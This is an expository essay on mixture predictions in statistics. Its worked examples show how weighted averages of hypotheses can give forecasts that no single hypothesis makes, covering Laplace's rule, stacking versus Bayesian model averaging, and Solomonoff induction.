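# Mixture predictions that no single weighted hypothesis makes

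## What a weighted mixture is, and what it means that no hypothesis makes its prediction

A mixture prediction is a weighted average of the forecasts of several hypotheses. A hypothesis here is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as a physical theory, a computer program, a weather model, or an expert's way of judging. The predictor weights each forecast by the credibility of its hypothesis, rather than following only the hypothesis with the best record.

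The method is old. Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if it has risen every day for five thousand years. He assumed that every day has the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and answered (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of days on record and k is the number of sunrises among them. Ryabko (2019) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that this formula is a mixture, because it averages over all possible values of the unknown probability, which start with equal weights. People who combine experts' probability judgements call the same operation a linear opinion pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces back at least to Stone's work in 1961.

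Averaging the predictions of several hypotheses can give an answer that none of them gives, and sometimes that answer is more accurate than all of theirs. When someone asks why a predictor expects a certain outcome, there may therefore be no single hypothesis that explains the forecast.

### Weights and how they change

Write p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on for the probabilities that the hypotheses give to an outcome x, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, which are positive and sum to one. The mixture prediction is

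p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

The prior weights are the weights chosen before any data come in. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes this choice as an expression of inductive assumptions, which on the usual Bayesian view nobody can justify in any absolute sense. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. The results are the posterior weights.

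The hypothesis "reliable" gives a probability of 0.9 that a bus comes on time on any given day, and "erratic" gives 0.5. With prior weights of one half each, the mixture gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the bus comes on time, the posterior weights are 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64 for "reliable" and 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.36 for "erratic". For the next day, the mixture gives 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

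*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the general form of a second way to calculate this number. The mixture's probability for two punctual days in a row is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.53, and dividing that by the 0.70 for the first day again gives 0.76. So averaging the hypotheses' probabilities for whole histories with the prior weights leads to the same prediction as averaging their probabilities for the next step with the posterior weights.

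Under both hypotheses, the days are independent and the forecast never changes, but the mixture's forecast moved from 0.70 to 0.76. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how people should respond to each other's degrees of belief, lists it as a drawback of averaging that it almost never preserves judgements of independence. This is not a drawback for a predictor that faces a sequence of outcomes, because the dependence between outcomes is what lets it learn from earlier ones.

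### Three ways to score a forecast

Whether a mixture does better than its components depends on the score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. In base 2 it is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a quarter gives two bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss over a sequence depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Over the two punctual days, the mixture's loss is −log₂ 0.53, or about 0.92 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for "reliable" and 2 bits for "erratic". A predictor's regret relative to a component is its total loss minus the component's, so regret is negative when the predictor did better. The mixture's regret is 0.61 bits relative to "reliable" and −1.08 bits relative to "erratic".

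Squared loss, also known as the Brier score, measures how far a prediction is from what happened. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With several outcomes, it is the sum of the squared gaps over all of them, including the ones that didn't happen.

The crudest score counts errors. It is 1 if the best guess, the outcome with the highest probability, is wrong and 0 if it is right. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) distinguishes three conventions for ties: crediting every outcome tied for the top, only one of them chosen by a fixed order, or none.

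Log loss and squared loss are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by stating exactly the probabilities he or she believes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Counting errors is not strictly proper, since it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same outcome the same score. Even strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data resolves the disagreement.

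Accuracy and squared loss can also rank two forecasts of a single event differently. In an example that Ahmadian takes up from earlier joint work, a forecast whose best guess is right has a squared loss of 0.653, as a nearly even split such as 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 would. The forecast 0.51, 0.49, 0 has a lower loss of 0.520 when the second outcome happens, even though its best guess is wrong. A claim that a mixture beats its components therefore means little unless the loss is specified.

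### What averaging cannot do, and what it can

A mixture's probability for a single event always lies between the lowest and the highest probability that any component gives. Replacing every pᵢ(x) in the sum with the largest of them cannot lower the sum, and because the weights sum to one, the new sum equals that largest value. The same argument with the smallest value gives the lower limit.

Some ways of combining opinions go outside these limits. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who sort chicks by sex and look at the same chick. One gives a probability of 0.7 that it is male, and the other gives 0.9. Equal averaging gives 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues defend a rule that multiplies instead, pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)), which gives about 0.95, higher than either person's figure. They call this effect synergy, which a mixture can't produce, and argue that it can be reasonable because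 each person may be responding to different cues, so that the two opinions support each other.

It follows that for any one event, some component gives the actual outcome at least as much probability as the mixture does, so over a single round the mixture cannot have a lower log loss than every component. The mixture can still give an answer that no component gives, for example when comparing the probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, left, middle and right, and two hypotheses with equal weights.

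| | Left | Middle | Right | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | right |
| Mixture | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | middle |

Every number in the bottom row lies within its limits, yet the mixture's best guess is the middle outcome, which is not the most probable outcome under either hypothesis. The middle outcome has the second-highest probability under both hypotheses, and a fairly high one, but each hypothesis has a different favourite. Averaging halves the probability of each favourite and leaves that of the middle outcome unchanged. A mixture of hypotheses over only two outcomes cannot produce a new best guess in this way, because an outcome with a probability below one half under every hypothesis stays below one half in the average. The middle outcome leads only while the weight of A is between one third and two thirds, so enough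 evidence for either hypothesis makes that hypothesis's favourite the mixture's best guess.

If the middle outcome occurs, A and B each make one error and the mixture makes none. The mixture also has a lower squared loss, 0.54 against 0.72 for each hypothesis. Log loss is the same for all three forecasts, because each gave the middle outcome a probability of 0.4. If the left outcome occurs, A does better than the mixture on all three scores. The mixture is also less confident, with a top probability of 0.4 where each hypothesis has 0.6. *Forecast combinations* describes this as a general effect, in which disagreement among forecasts makes their average less sharp. This can leave the average underconfident, or it can correct for overconfidence in the individual forecasts.

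The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on 18 and 21 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Their equal mixture has a single peak at 19.5 degrees, where neither forecast peaks. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) states that an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width has one central peak if their centres are at most two standard deviations apart, and two peaks if they are farther apart.

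In two dimensions, a mixture can have more peaks than components. An example from Améndola and colleagues averages two elongated bell curves. The one centred on (1, 0) is wide horizontally and narrow vertically, and the one centred on (0, 1) is narrow horizontally and wide vertically. The mixture has a peak near each centre and a third near (0, 0), where the two long ridges cross. The third peak is the highest by about a quarter, so the mixture's best prediction takes its vertical position from the component that is narrow vertically and its horizontal position from the one that is narrow horizontally. Nguyen (2026), in *Bounds on the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture Density*, makes the general point that a peak in the density need not correspond to any single component.

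A prediction that no single hypothesis makes may not be sensible. If the two temperature forecasts were centred on 10 and 30 degrees, the single number with the smallest expected squared error would be 20 degrees, to which both forecasts give almost no probability. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) warns of this problem and recommends using the peaks of the distribution instead of its mean.

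A mixture can also give new answers when it forecasts over time, since the best hypothesis can change from one round to the next, and when it answers several questions at once, since it can take each part of its answer from a different hypothesis.

### Testing an explanation that points at one hypothesis

If someone attributes a mixture's prediction of x to a single hypothesis, we can check the explanation by asking whether that hypothesis makes the same prediction, how large its share of the mixture's prediction is, and whether removing it would change the mixture's prediction.

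Whether a hypothesis agrees with the mixture is the simplest thing to check, once we specify what "the same prediction" refers to. In the three-outcome example, A and B both give the middle outcome a probability of 0.4, exactly as the mixture does. Either could therefore account for that probability, but neither could account for the mixture's best guess, because neither has the same best guess.

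The share is the part of the mixture's probability for x that the hypothesis supplies, wᵢpᵢ(x)/p(x). The shares of all the hypotheses sum to one. Statisticians who fit mixtures to data call this quantity the responsibility of a component, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines it as the posterior probability that the component generated the data point. A study of plasma physics, *Characterizing magnetic reconnection regions using Gaussian mixture models on particle velocity distributions* (2019), follows a textbook by Bishop in reading it as the responsibility that a component takes for explaining an observation. That the share of a forecast and the posterior weight are the same number takes two lines to prove:

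posterior weight of hypothesis i after x = wᵢpᵢ(x) / (w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …), by Bayes' rule;

the denominator is p(x), so this equals wᵢpᵢ(x)/p(x), the share.

We can therefore compute in advance how much weight each hypothesis will have if the prediction comes true. A hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did. Nguyen uses these updated weights, or shares, in a proof which implies that, when all the bell curves have the same shape, every peak of the mixture lies at the average of the curves' centres, weighted by their shares at that peak.

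*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models work by removing input features and observing what changes. It traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one where it is absent. The paper is about model inputs, but the idea also applies to hypotheses. We can delete one hypothesis, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and check whether the mixture still makes the prediction.

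In the example, neither A nor B makes the best guess, which is the middle outcome. Each has a share of 0.5 × 0.4/0.4, or one half, so if the middle outcome occurs, the weights don't change, giving no evidence about which hypothesis is right. Removing A moves the best guess to the right, and removing B moves it to the left, so both hypotheses are indispensable to it. An accurate explanation of the guess has to mention both and their disagreement about the ends.

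The tests' results can differ even more with other weights. If A has a weight of 0.65 and B has 0.35, the mixture becomes 0.39, 0.40, 0.21. A then supplies 65% of the middle outcome's probability but still has a different best guess from the mixture. If A and B instead have equal weights, we can add a hypothesis C, with a weight of 0.01, that gives the middle outcome a probability of 1. C makes the same best guess as the mixture but explains almost nothing about it, because C supplies only about 2.5% of the middle outcome's probability and the mixture's best guess is the same without C.

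The removal test has a weakness known from the philosophy of causation. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) consider an election won by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would have made no difference, so by the removal test no vote mattered. They instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If the number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other votes must change first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, whereas in a 6–5 election each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

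Mixtures with many similar hypotheses behave the same way. If we replace A and B with eleven identical copies each, all equally weighted, the mixture stays the same. Removing one copy of A now changes the probabilities to about 0.29, 0.40 and 0.31, and the best guess stays in the middle. We have to remove five copies of A before removing one more moves the best guess to the right, which gives each copy a responsibility of 1/6, as in the election. So the result of the simple removal test depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Shares don't have this problem because they add. Each copy of A has a share of 1/22, and together the eleven copies make up the same half that A supplied on its own.

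## Two biased coins and a fair one: when averaging beats every hypothesis and when it cannot

Laplace's formula for sunrises also applies to a coin with an unknown bias θ, the probability of heads. Each value of θ is one hypothesis and, like the two hypotheses about the bus, never changes its forecast. The forecast from the mixture of all the biases changes with the tosses observed, so no single bias can match the mixture's forecasts for several tosses at once.

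### Laplace's rule

Suppose every bias between 0 and 1 starts with the same weight. There are infinitely many of them, so the weighted sum becomes an integral. A coin with bias θ gives a particular sequence of h heads and t tails the probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, and the mixture therefore gives that sequence

∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

To get the probability that the next toss comes up heads, we divide the mixture's probability for the sequence with one more head by its probability for the sequence so far. Nearly all the factorials cancel:

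[(h + 1)! t! / (h + t + 2)!] ÷ [h! t! / (h + t + 1)!] = (h + 1)/(h + t + 2)

This is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), the fraction of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the actual tosses.

After three heads in three tosses, the rule gives 4/5 for another head. If that head comes, the rule gives 5/6 for the next one, so the probability of two more heads is 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3. A coin with bias 0.8 also gives 4/5 for the next head, but only 0.64 for the next two. A bias of about 0.816 gives 2/3 for two heads but 0.816 for one, so no single bias matches the rule on both. The gap widens with longer runs. For ten more heads, the mixture gives 2/7, or about 0.29, and the coin with bias 0.8 gives 0.11. The mixture gives long runs a higher probability because every further head shifts weight towards the higher biases.

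### De Finetti's theorem

Laplace started from hypotheses about the bias, but a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that a forecaster who never mentions a bias can learn to make the same predictions.

A forecaster treats tosses as exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability, so that head-head-tail is exactly as probable as tail-head-head. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, state the theorem for observations of any kind. For coins it runs as follows. If a forecaster treats an infinite sequence of tosses as exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution π of weights over the biases for which

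P(a sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ).

The forecaster must also be certain that the fraction of heads will approach some limit, and π describes the forecaster's uncertainty about what that limit is.

A finite exchangeable sequence, unlike an infinite one, need not be a mixture of independent draws. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable, but two whites have probability zero. Any mixture of independent draws that gives white a probability of one half on each draw must give two whites a probability of at least one quarter, so no such mixture fits.

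The tosses are independent under each bias, so their dependence in the forecaster's probabilities comes entirely from averaging over θ, and the forecaster learns only by updating the weights. Fortini and Petrone stress that no toss physically affects the next, but each carries information about the others. The formula doesn't describe how the data arose. Someone who draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition can calculate as if chance had first picked the composition and then the balls, even though the composition was fixed all along.

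The theorem also means that a forecaster doesn't need to use the hypotheses. Laplace's rule, for example, can be applied just by counting heads and tails. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions under which a forecasting rule is exchangeable: the forecast must ignore the order of past results, and it must give the next two results the same probability in either order. Laplace's rule meets the first because it uses only the counts. It meets the second because, after h heads and t tails in n tosses, head-then-tail and tail-then-head both have probability (h + 1)(t + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Someone who uses the rule therefore makes exactly the same forecasts as someone who averages over all biases with equal prior weights. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the general version, that coherent prediction of exchangeable data is equivalent to Bayesian updating about an unknown distribution.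 According to Fortini and Petrone, de Finetti regarded parameters such as θ as only a tool for predicting future observations from past ones.

### Two wrong hypotheses and a fair coin

Laplace's hypotheses include every possible bias, so one of them is always right. If we keep only two, with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and prior weights of one half each, and toss a fair coin, the set is misspecified because neither bias is 0.5.

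Two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, but the coin is fair. Each hypothesis therefore has an even chance of assigning the outcome a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and its expected log loss per toss is ½ × 0.322 + ½ × 2.322 = 1.322 bits. A forecaster who always weights the hypotheses equally gives heads a probability of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5 and loses exactly 1 bit per toss, the lowest expected loss possible on a fair coin. Averaging works here because one hypothesis is 0.3 too low and the other is 0.3 too high, so their errors cancel.

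Bayes' rule, however, changes the weights after every toss. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. When heads lead by one, the hypothesis 0.8 has a weight of 0.80 and the mixture forecasts heads with probability 0.68. A lead of two raises these figures to 0.94 and 0.76, and a lead of three to 0.985 and 0.79. The mixture gives the correct forecast only when heads and tails are level.

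Suppose that 100 tosses produce 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.8 | 55 × 0.322 + 45 × 2.322 | 122.2 |
| Bias 0.2 | 55 × 2.322 + 45 × 0.322 | 142.2 |
| Bayesian mixture | −log₂(½ × 2^−122.2 + ½ × 2^−142.2) | 123.2 |
| Weights fixed at one half | 100 × 1 | 100 |

The Bayesian mixture does much worse than the fixed one and slightly worse than the better hypothesis. Its odds in favour of 0.8 are now 4¹⁰, more than a million to one, and it will keep giving heads a probability of almost exactly 0.8 until the number of tails gets close to the number of heads.

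Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. They use biases of 0.4 and 0.6, which are harder to tell apart, and calculate how often both hypotheses keep more than 1% of the weight. This happens in 27% of runs after 1,000 tosses and in 0.9% after a million. In the limit one hypothesis gets all the weight, and it is equally likely to be either one. If the lower bias is 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth and eventually gets all the weight, but after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still has over 99% of the weight in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu are interested in evolutionary trees, for which biologists routinely get suspiciously high probabilities. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind gave one tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same behaviour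 in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to explain the forecast. After 55 heads, the hypothesis that the coin has a bias of 0.8 accounts for the Bayesian mixture's forecast almost perfectly by any of the three tests, but it is false. After 45 heads, the equally false hypothesis that the bias is 0.2 would have accounted for the forecast instead.

### Why a Bayesian mixture never wins in hindsight

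In the table, the Bayesian mixture did slightly worse than the best hypothesis, and could not have done better than it. As with a single event, the mixture's probability for the whole observed sequence x is an average of the hypotheses' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A lower probability means a higher log loss, so the mixture's total loss is at least that of the hypothesis that does best on x.

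The mixture cannot fall far behind the best hypothesis either. The weighted sum p(x) is at least as large as any one of its terms wᵢpᵢ(x), so the mixture's loss is at most the component's loss plus log₂(1/wᵢ). Ryabko stresses that this bound holds whatever process produces the data, and that the extra term depends only on the prior weight. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's loss is always between zero and one bit more than that of the better hypothesis.

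The same proof doesn't apply to fixed weights, which beat the better hypothesis by 22.2 bits, because the Bayesian mixture averages the probabilities of whole sequences, whereas the fixed mixture averages toss by toss and then multiplies the averages. Multiplying out that product of 100 averages gives 2¹⁰⁰ terms, one for each way of choosing between the two hypotheses on every toss. Keeping the weights fixed is therefore equivalent to running a Bayesian mixture over 2¹⁰⁰ switching hypotheses of the form "0.8 on the first toss, 0.2 on the second" and so on. The inequality holds for this larger set. Its best member in hindsight uses 0.8 for every head and 0.2 for every tail and loses only 32.2 bits, far less than the fixed mixture's 100. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes fixed weights, under the name of elementwise mixtures, as a scheme that doesn't take into account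 how well each expert has done in the past. On a fair coin, past performance doesn't help predict the next toss.

The inequality compares the mixture with the component that does best in hindsight. With infinitely many hypotheses, the best component can keep changing, so a mixture can for a time beat any component chosen in advance. The inequality also depends on log loss, since under other losses a mixture can beat all its components even in hindsight.

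### How it can still win in expectation

Nobody knows beforehand which hypothesis will turn out best. In 100 tosses, a fair coin is as likely to give 55 heads as 45. The hypothesis 0.8 loses 122.2 bits in the first case and 142.2 in the second, an average of 132.2, and the hypothesis 0.2 has the same average. The Bayesian mixture loses 123.2 bits in both cases, always slightly more than the better hypothesis, but a hypothesis picked in advance is equally likely to be the worse one.

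With posterior weights, the mixture's expected loss over 100 fair tosses is about 125.1 bits, 7 bits less than either hypothesis. This advantage grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so it shrinks toward zero per toss. After 10,000 tosses, the total advantage is about 79 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per toss, whereas fixed weights reduce the loss by 0.322 bits on every toss.

The mixture does far better if one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and tosses it 100 times. Each hypothesis again has an expected loss of 132.2 bits, because it is equally likely to be right or badly wrong. The true bias loses 72.2 bits on average, so the Bayesian mixture loses at most 73.2 on average.

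Statisticians often repeat a claim that relies on this second kind of expectation. For example, *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) cites Madigan and Raftery (1994) for the claim that the Bayesian average predicts better than any single model. If p is the mixture and we take the expectation with p's own probabilities, then no forecast can have a lower expected log loss than p, because log loss is proper. So the claim is right if the prior weights correctly describe how the true hypothesis is chosen. It doesn't cover a fair coin when the set contains only 0.2 and 0.8, and on observed data the Bayesian mixture can't beat the best hypothesis in the set anyway.

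### Minka: Bayesian model averaging is not model combination

Weighting statistical models by their posterior probabilities is usually called Bayesian model averaging. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection" and objects to treating it as a way of pooling the strengths of several models. He was replying to Pedro Domingos, who had compared several ways of combining models on benchmark data and was surprised that Bayesian averaging did worst. Minka was not surprised, because Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all of the data, and the weights are spread out only while there are too few data to identify it.

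Minka's example uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is one hypothesis about where the class is. An equally weighted vote of the three circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the training data grow. Minka adds that this would eventually happen even with error rates as close as 20% and 19.99%.

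Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes the average of the hypotheses' losses from the loss of their average forecast. For the two coins, the first is 1.322 bits per toss and the second, with equal weights, is 1 bit. By Jensen's inequality, the second is never higher than the first. As data accumulate, the posterior weights settle on the single hypothesis with the lowest loss, because that minimizes the average loss. Masegosa proves that these weights are also best for prediction only if no average of the hypotheses comes closer to the true process than the best single hypothesis does. That condition fails here, because the equal-weight average of 0.2 and 0.8 matches the fair coin exactly.

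Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, recall that Laplace used the same uniform prior in 1781 to study births, and found a probability of about 10⁻⁴² that girls are born at a higher rate than boys. He wanted to know the parameter, whereas people who train neural networks want good predictions and don't care about the values of individual weights. In the paper's example, the data come from two widely separated bell curves, and each hypothesis is a single, narrower bell curve. After five observations, the Bayesian mixture's expected loss is 9.6 bits per observation above that of the true distribution, and this excess rises to 10.0 bits with unlimited data. Yet the right weighting of the same hypotheses would reproduce the true distribution exactly, and the paper's alternative method gets within 0.38 bits using the five observations.

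Minka's remedy is to keep Bayes' rule but assume that some weighted combination of the hypotheses produced the data, and to average over the possible combinations. For the two coins, a combination that gives the 0.8 coin a weight of w forecasts heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6w, so the combinations cover every bias from 0.2 to 0.8, and the resulting method is very similar to Laplace's rule. With a uniform prior on w, this larger mixture loses 101.6 bits on the 55 heads and 45 tails, and Laplace's rule loses 102.3. Both losses are close to the fixed mixture's 100 bits, and neither method requires knowing in advance that equal weights on the two coins are the right ones.

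*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that the number of extra bits needed to learn the best fixed weights grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) points out that keeping up with the best fixed combination of experts is a more demanding goal than keeping up with the best single expert. Ryabko, whose advice for misspecified sets is similar to Minka's, recommends making the set large enough to contain the process that produces the data, because otherwise every mixture of its members may be useless.

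### Stacking

Another remedy is to give up posterior weights and choose whatever weights predict best. Statisticians call this stacking. It began in the 1990s as a way of averaging point forecasts, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions. For each observation yᵢ, every model makes a forecast after fitting to all the other observations, which stops it from scoring well by memorising yᵢ. Stacking then picks the weights, positive or zero and summing to one, that maximise

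log(w₁p₁(yᵢ | the rest) + w₂p₂(yᵢ | the rest) + …), summed over all i.

Stacking averages the forecasts before taking the logarithm, so it chooses weights to minimize the loss of the average forecast. Our two coins have no parameters to fit. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, stacking gives the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.583, which makes the forecast probability of heads 0.55. On further tosses of the fair coin, this forecast has an expected loss of about 1.007 bits per toss.

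Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging ends up with the curve at 3 alone. Stacking keeps a combination of curves and predicts better, except in very small samples. As they add copies of the curve at 4, each with its own prior weight, Bayesian averaging drifts towards 4 and predicts worse. Stacking is unaffected because the copies add no new combinations.

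In another simulation, 15 variables influence an outcome and each model uses only one of them. Stacking performs best. Bayesian averaging always beats selecting a single model, but its advantage vanishes as the data grow and its weight concentrates on one model.

Stacking's weights can be unstable in small samples. Vassend (2026) tries to fix this in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*. He first estimates each model's optimism, meaning how much better it does on the data it was fitted to than on new data, and gives the more optimistic models lower starting weights. He then chooses final weights by balancing the score of the average forecast against the distance from these starting weights. In his experiments the method does as well as stacking or better, especially with little data. He mentions that McLatchie and colleagues independently proposed a variant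 in 2025 for weighting the parameter values within one Bayesian model.

Recent applications mostly adopt stacking because nobody believes any candidate model is true. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) gives this reason for using it to study the health effects of air pollution. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) combines three models of stars and lets the weights vary from star to star, so each model can count for more where it predicts well.

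A recent test suggests that the choice of weights matters less in practice than one might hope. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model reads a plain description of a problem and writes many candidate statistical models, and the system averages their conclusions using posterior weights. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced those weights with a form of stacking. A language model wrote 250 programs for each of three tasks, predicting the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing.

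| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and the differences are negligible, though ten counties per task are too few to rule out a real advantage for either method. The weights are very different. For hurricanes, the Bayesian method gives all its weight to one program, which isn't among the three that stacking uses. The two methods therefore give incompatible answers about which program is behind the forecast, even though they predict about equally well.

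### What explains a forecast of 4/5?

After three heads, the hypothesis θ = 0.8 is an obvious candidate for explaining Laplace's forecast, because it agrees exactly with the mixture about the next toss. But θ = 0.8 fails the agreement test for the next two tosses. The probability that both land heads is 0.64 under that hypothesis and 2/3 under the mixture.

A bias of exactly 0.8 contributes nothing to the forecast, because only a range of biases can have a nonzero share. After three heads, the posterior density at bias θ is proportional to θ³, and the density of its contribution to the forecast is proportional to θ⁴. The biases from 0.75 to 0.85 together supply 0.85⁵ − 0.75⁵, or about 21%, of the probability of another head. Those above 0.9 supply 41%, though each gives heads a higher probability than the forecast does. The shares also depend on what is being forecast, and for ten more heads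 in a row, the biases above 0.9 supply 77%.

Removing θ = 0.8 does not change the forecast. Removing the range from 0.75 to 0.85 only moves it from 0.800 to 0.799, because the biases on either side balance out. Removing everything above 0.9 lowers it to 0.72.

The forecast depends much more simply on the data and the prior weights. If one of the three tosses had been a tail, it would be 3/5. If the forecaster had started out fairly confident that the coin was fair, with weights equivalent to ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails instead of one of each, it would be 13/23, or about 0.57. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the number of heads and tails can calculate the forecast exactly, without considering any particular bias.

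## Solomonoff induction: a mixture over all programs

Laplace's hypotheses cover only the possible biases of a coin. His rule gives the next bit even odds after 0101010101, because it counts the 0s and 1s and ignores their order. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, proposed a mixture that also covers every other pattern a computer can produce, and a few years later the mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous. No computer can calculate the mixture's forecasts exactly, so it is an ideal rather than a working method. Whether any hypothesis in it makes the same prediction as the mixture depends on what we count as a hypothesis.

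### Programs fed with coin tosses

The construction starts from a simple kind of computer, the monotone Turing machine. It reads a tape of zeros and ones from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, which it can never erase. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, call such a machine universal if it can simulate all the others. Each machine has a code word, and when the tape starts with that code word, the universal machine processes the rest of the tape as that machine would. No code word is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where each one ends.

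Now fill the tape by tossing a fair coin for every bit, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the sequence x. A given string of ℓ bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p. A program is minimal for x if it makes the output begin with x and no shorter prefix of it does. Counting only minimal programs avoids counting the same tape twice. After x, the predicted probability that the next bit is a is M(xa)/M(x), the same kind of ratio that gave Laplace's rule.

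Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs matter. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 2⁻¹⁰/(2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁴) = 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next bit is 0, the second program drops out, because Bayes' rule here amounts to deleting the programs that got a bit wrong.

The tape's contents determine the whole output, so each tape is a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to one of the two possible next bits, unless its output stops. None of these hypotheses ever assigns a bit a probability such as 0.94 or one half.

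### How deterministic programs produce a forecast of one half

Suppose the data x are n tosses of a fair coin. One of the machines that the universal machine can imitate copies its input to its output. If the copier's code word has c bits, a tape reproduces x through the copier when it begins with the code word followed by x. The next bit on the tape then becomes the next bit of output. That bit is 0 on half of these tapes and 1 on the other half, so each group has a weight of 2^(−(c+n+1)), and together the copier's programs give a probability of exactly one half that the next bit is 1.

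Another program could upset this balance only by reproducing x from fewer bits. This is rarely possible for random data because there are too few short programs: fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows more generally that if some program can calculate the true probabilities, the mixture's forecasts converge to them with probability one. On fair tosses, the forecasts therefore approach one half.

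A mixture over inputs can also reproduce the probabilities of a biased coin. Suppose a machine reads its input in pairs of bits, writing 0 for the pair 00 and 1 for each of the other three. Then 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 six-bit inputs make it write 110, each with a weight of 2⁻⁶. Their total weight is 9/64 = ¾ × ¾ × ¼, the probability of 110 under a coin that gives 1 with probability ¾. Of the tapes that begin with one of these nine inputs, three quarters produce a 1 next.

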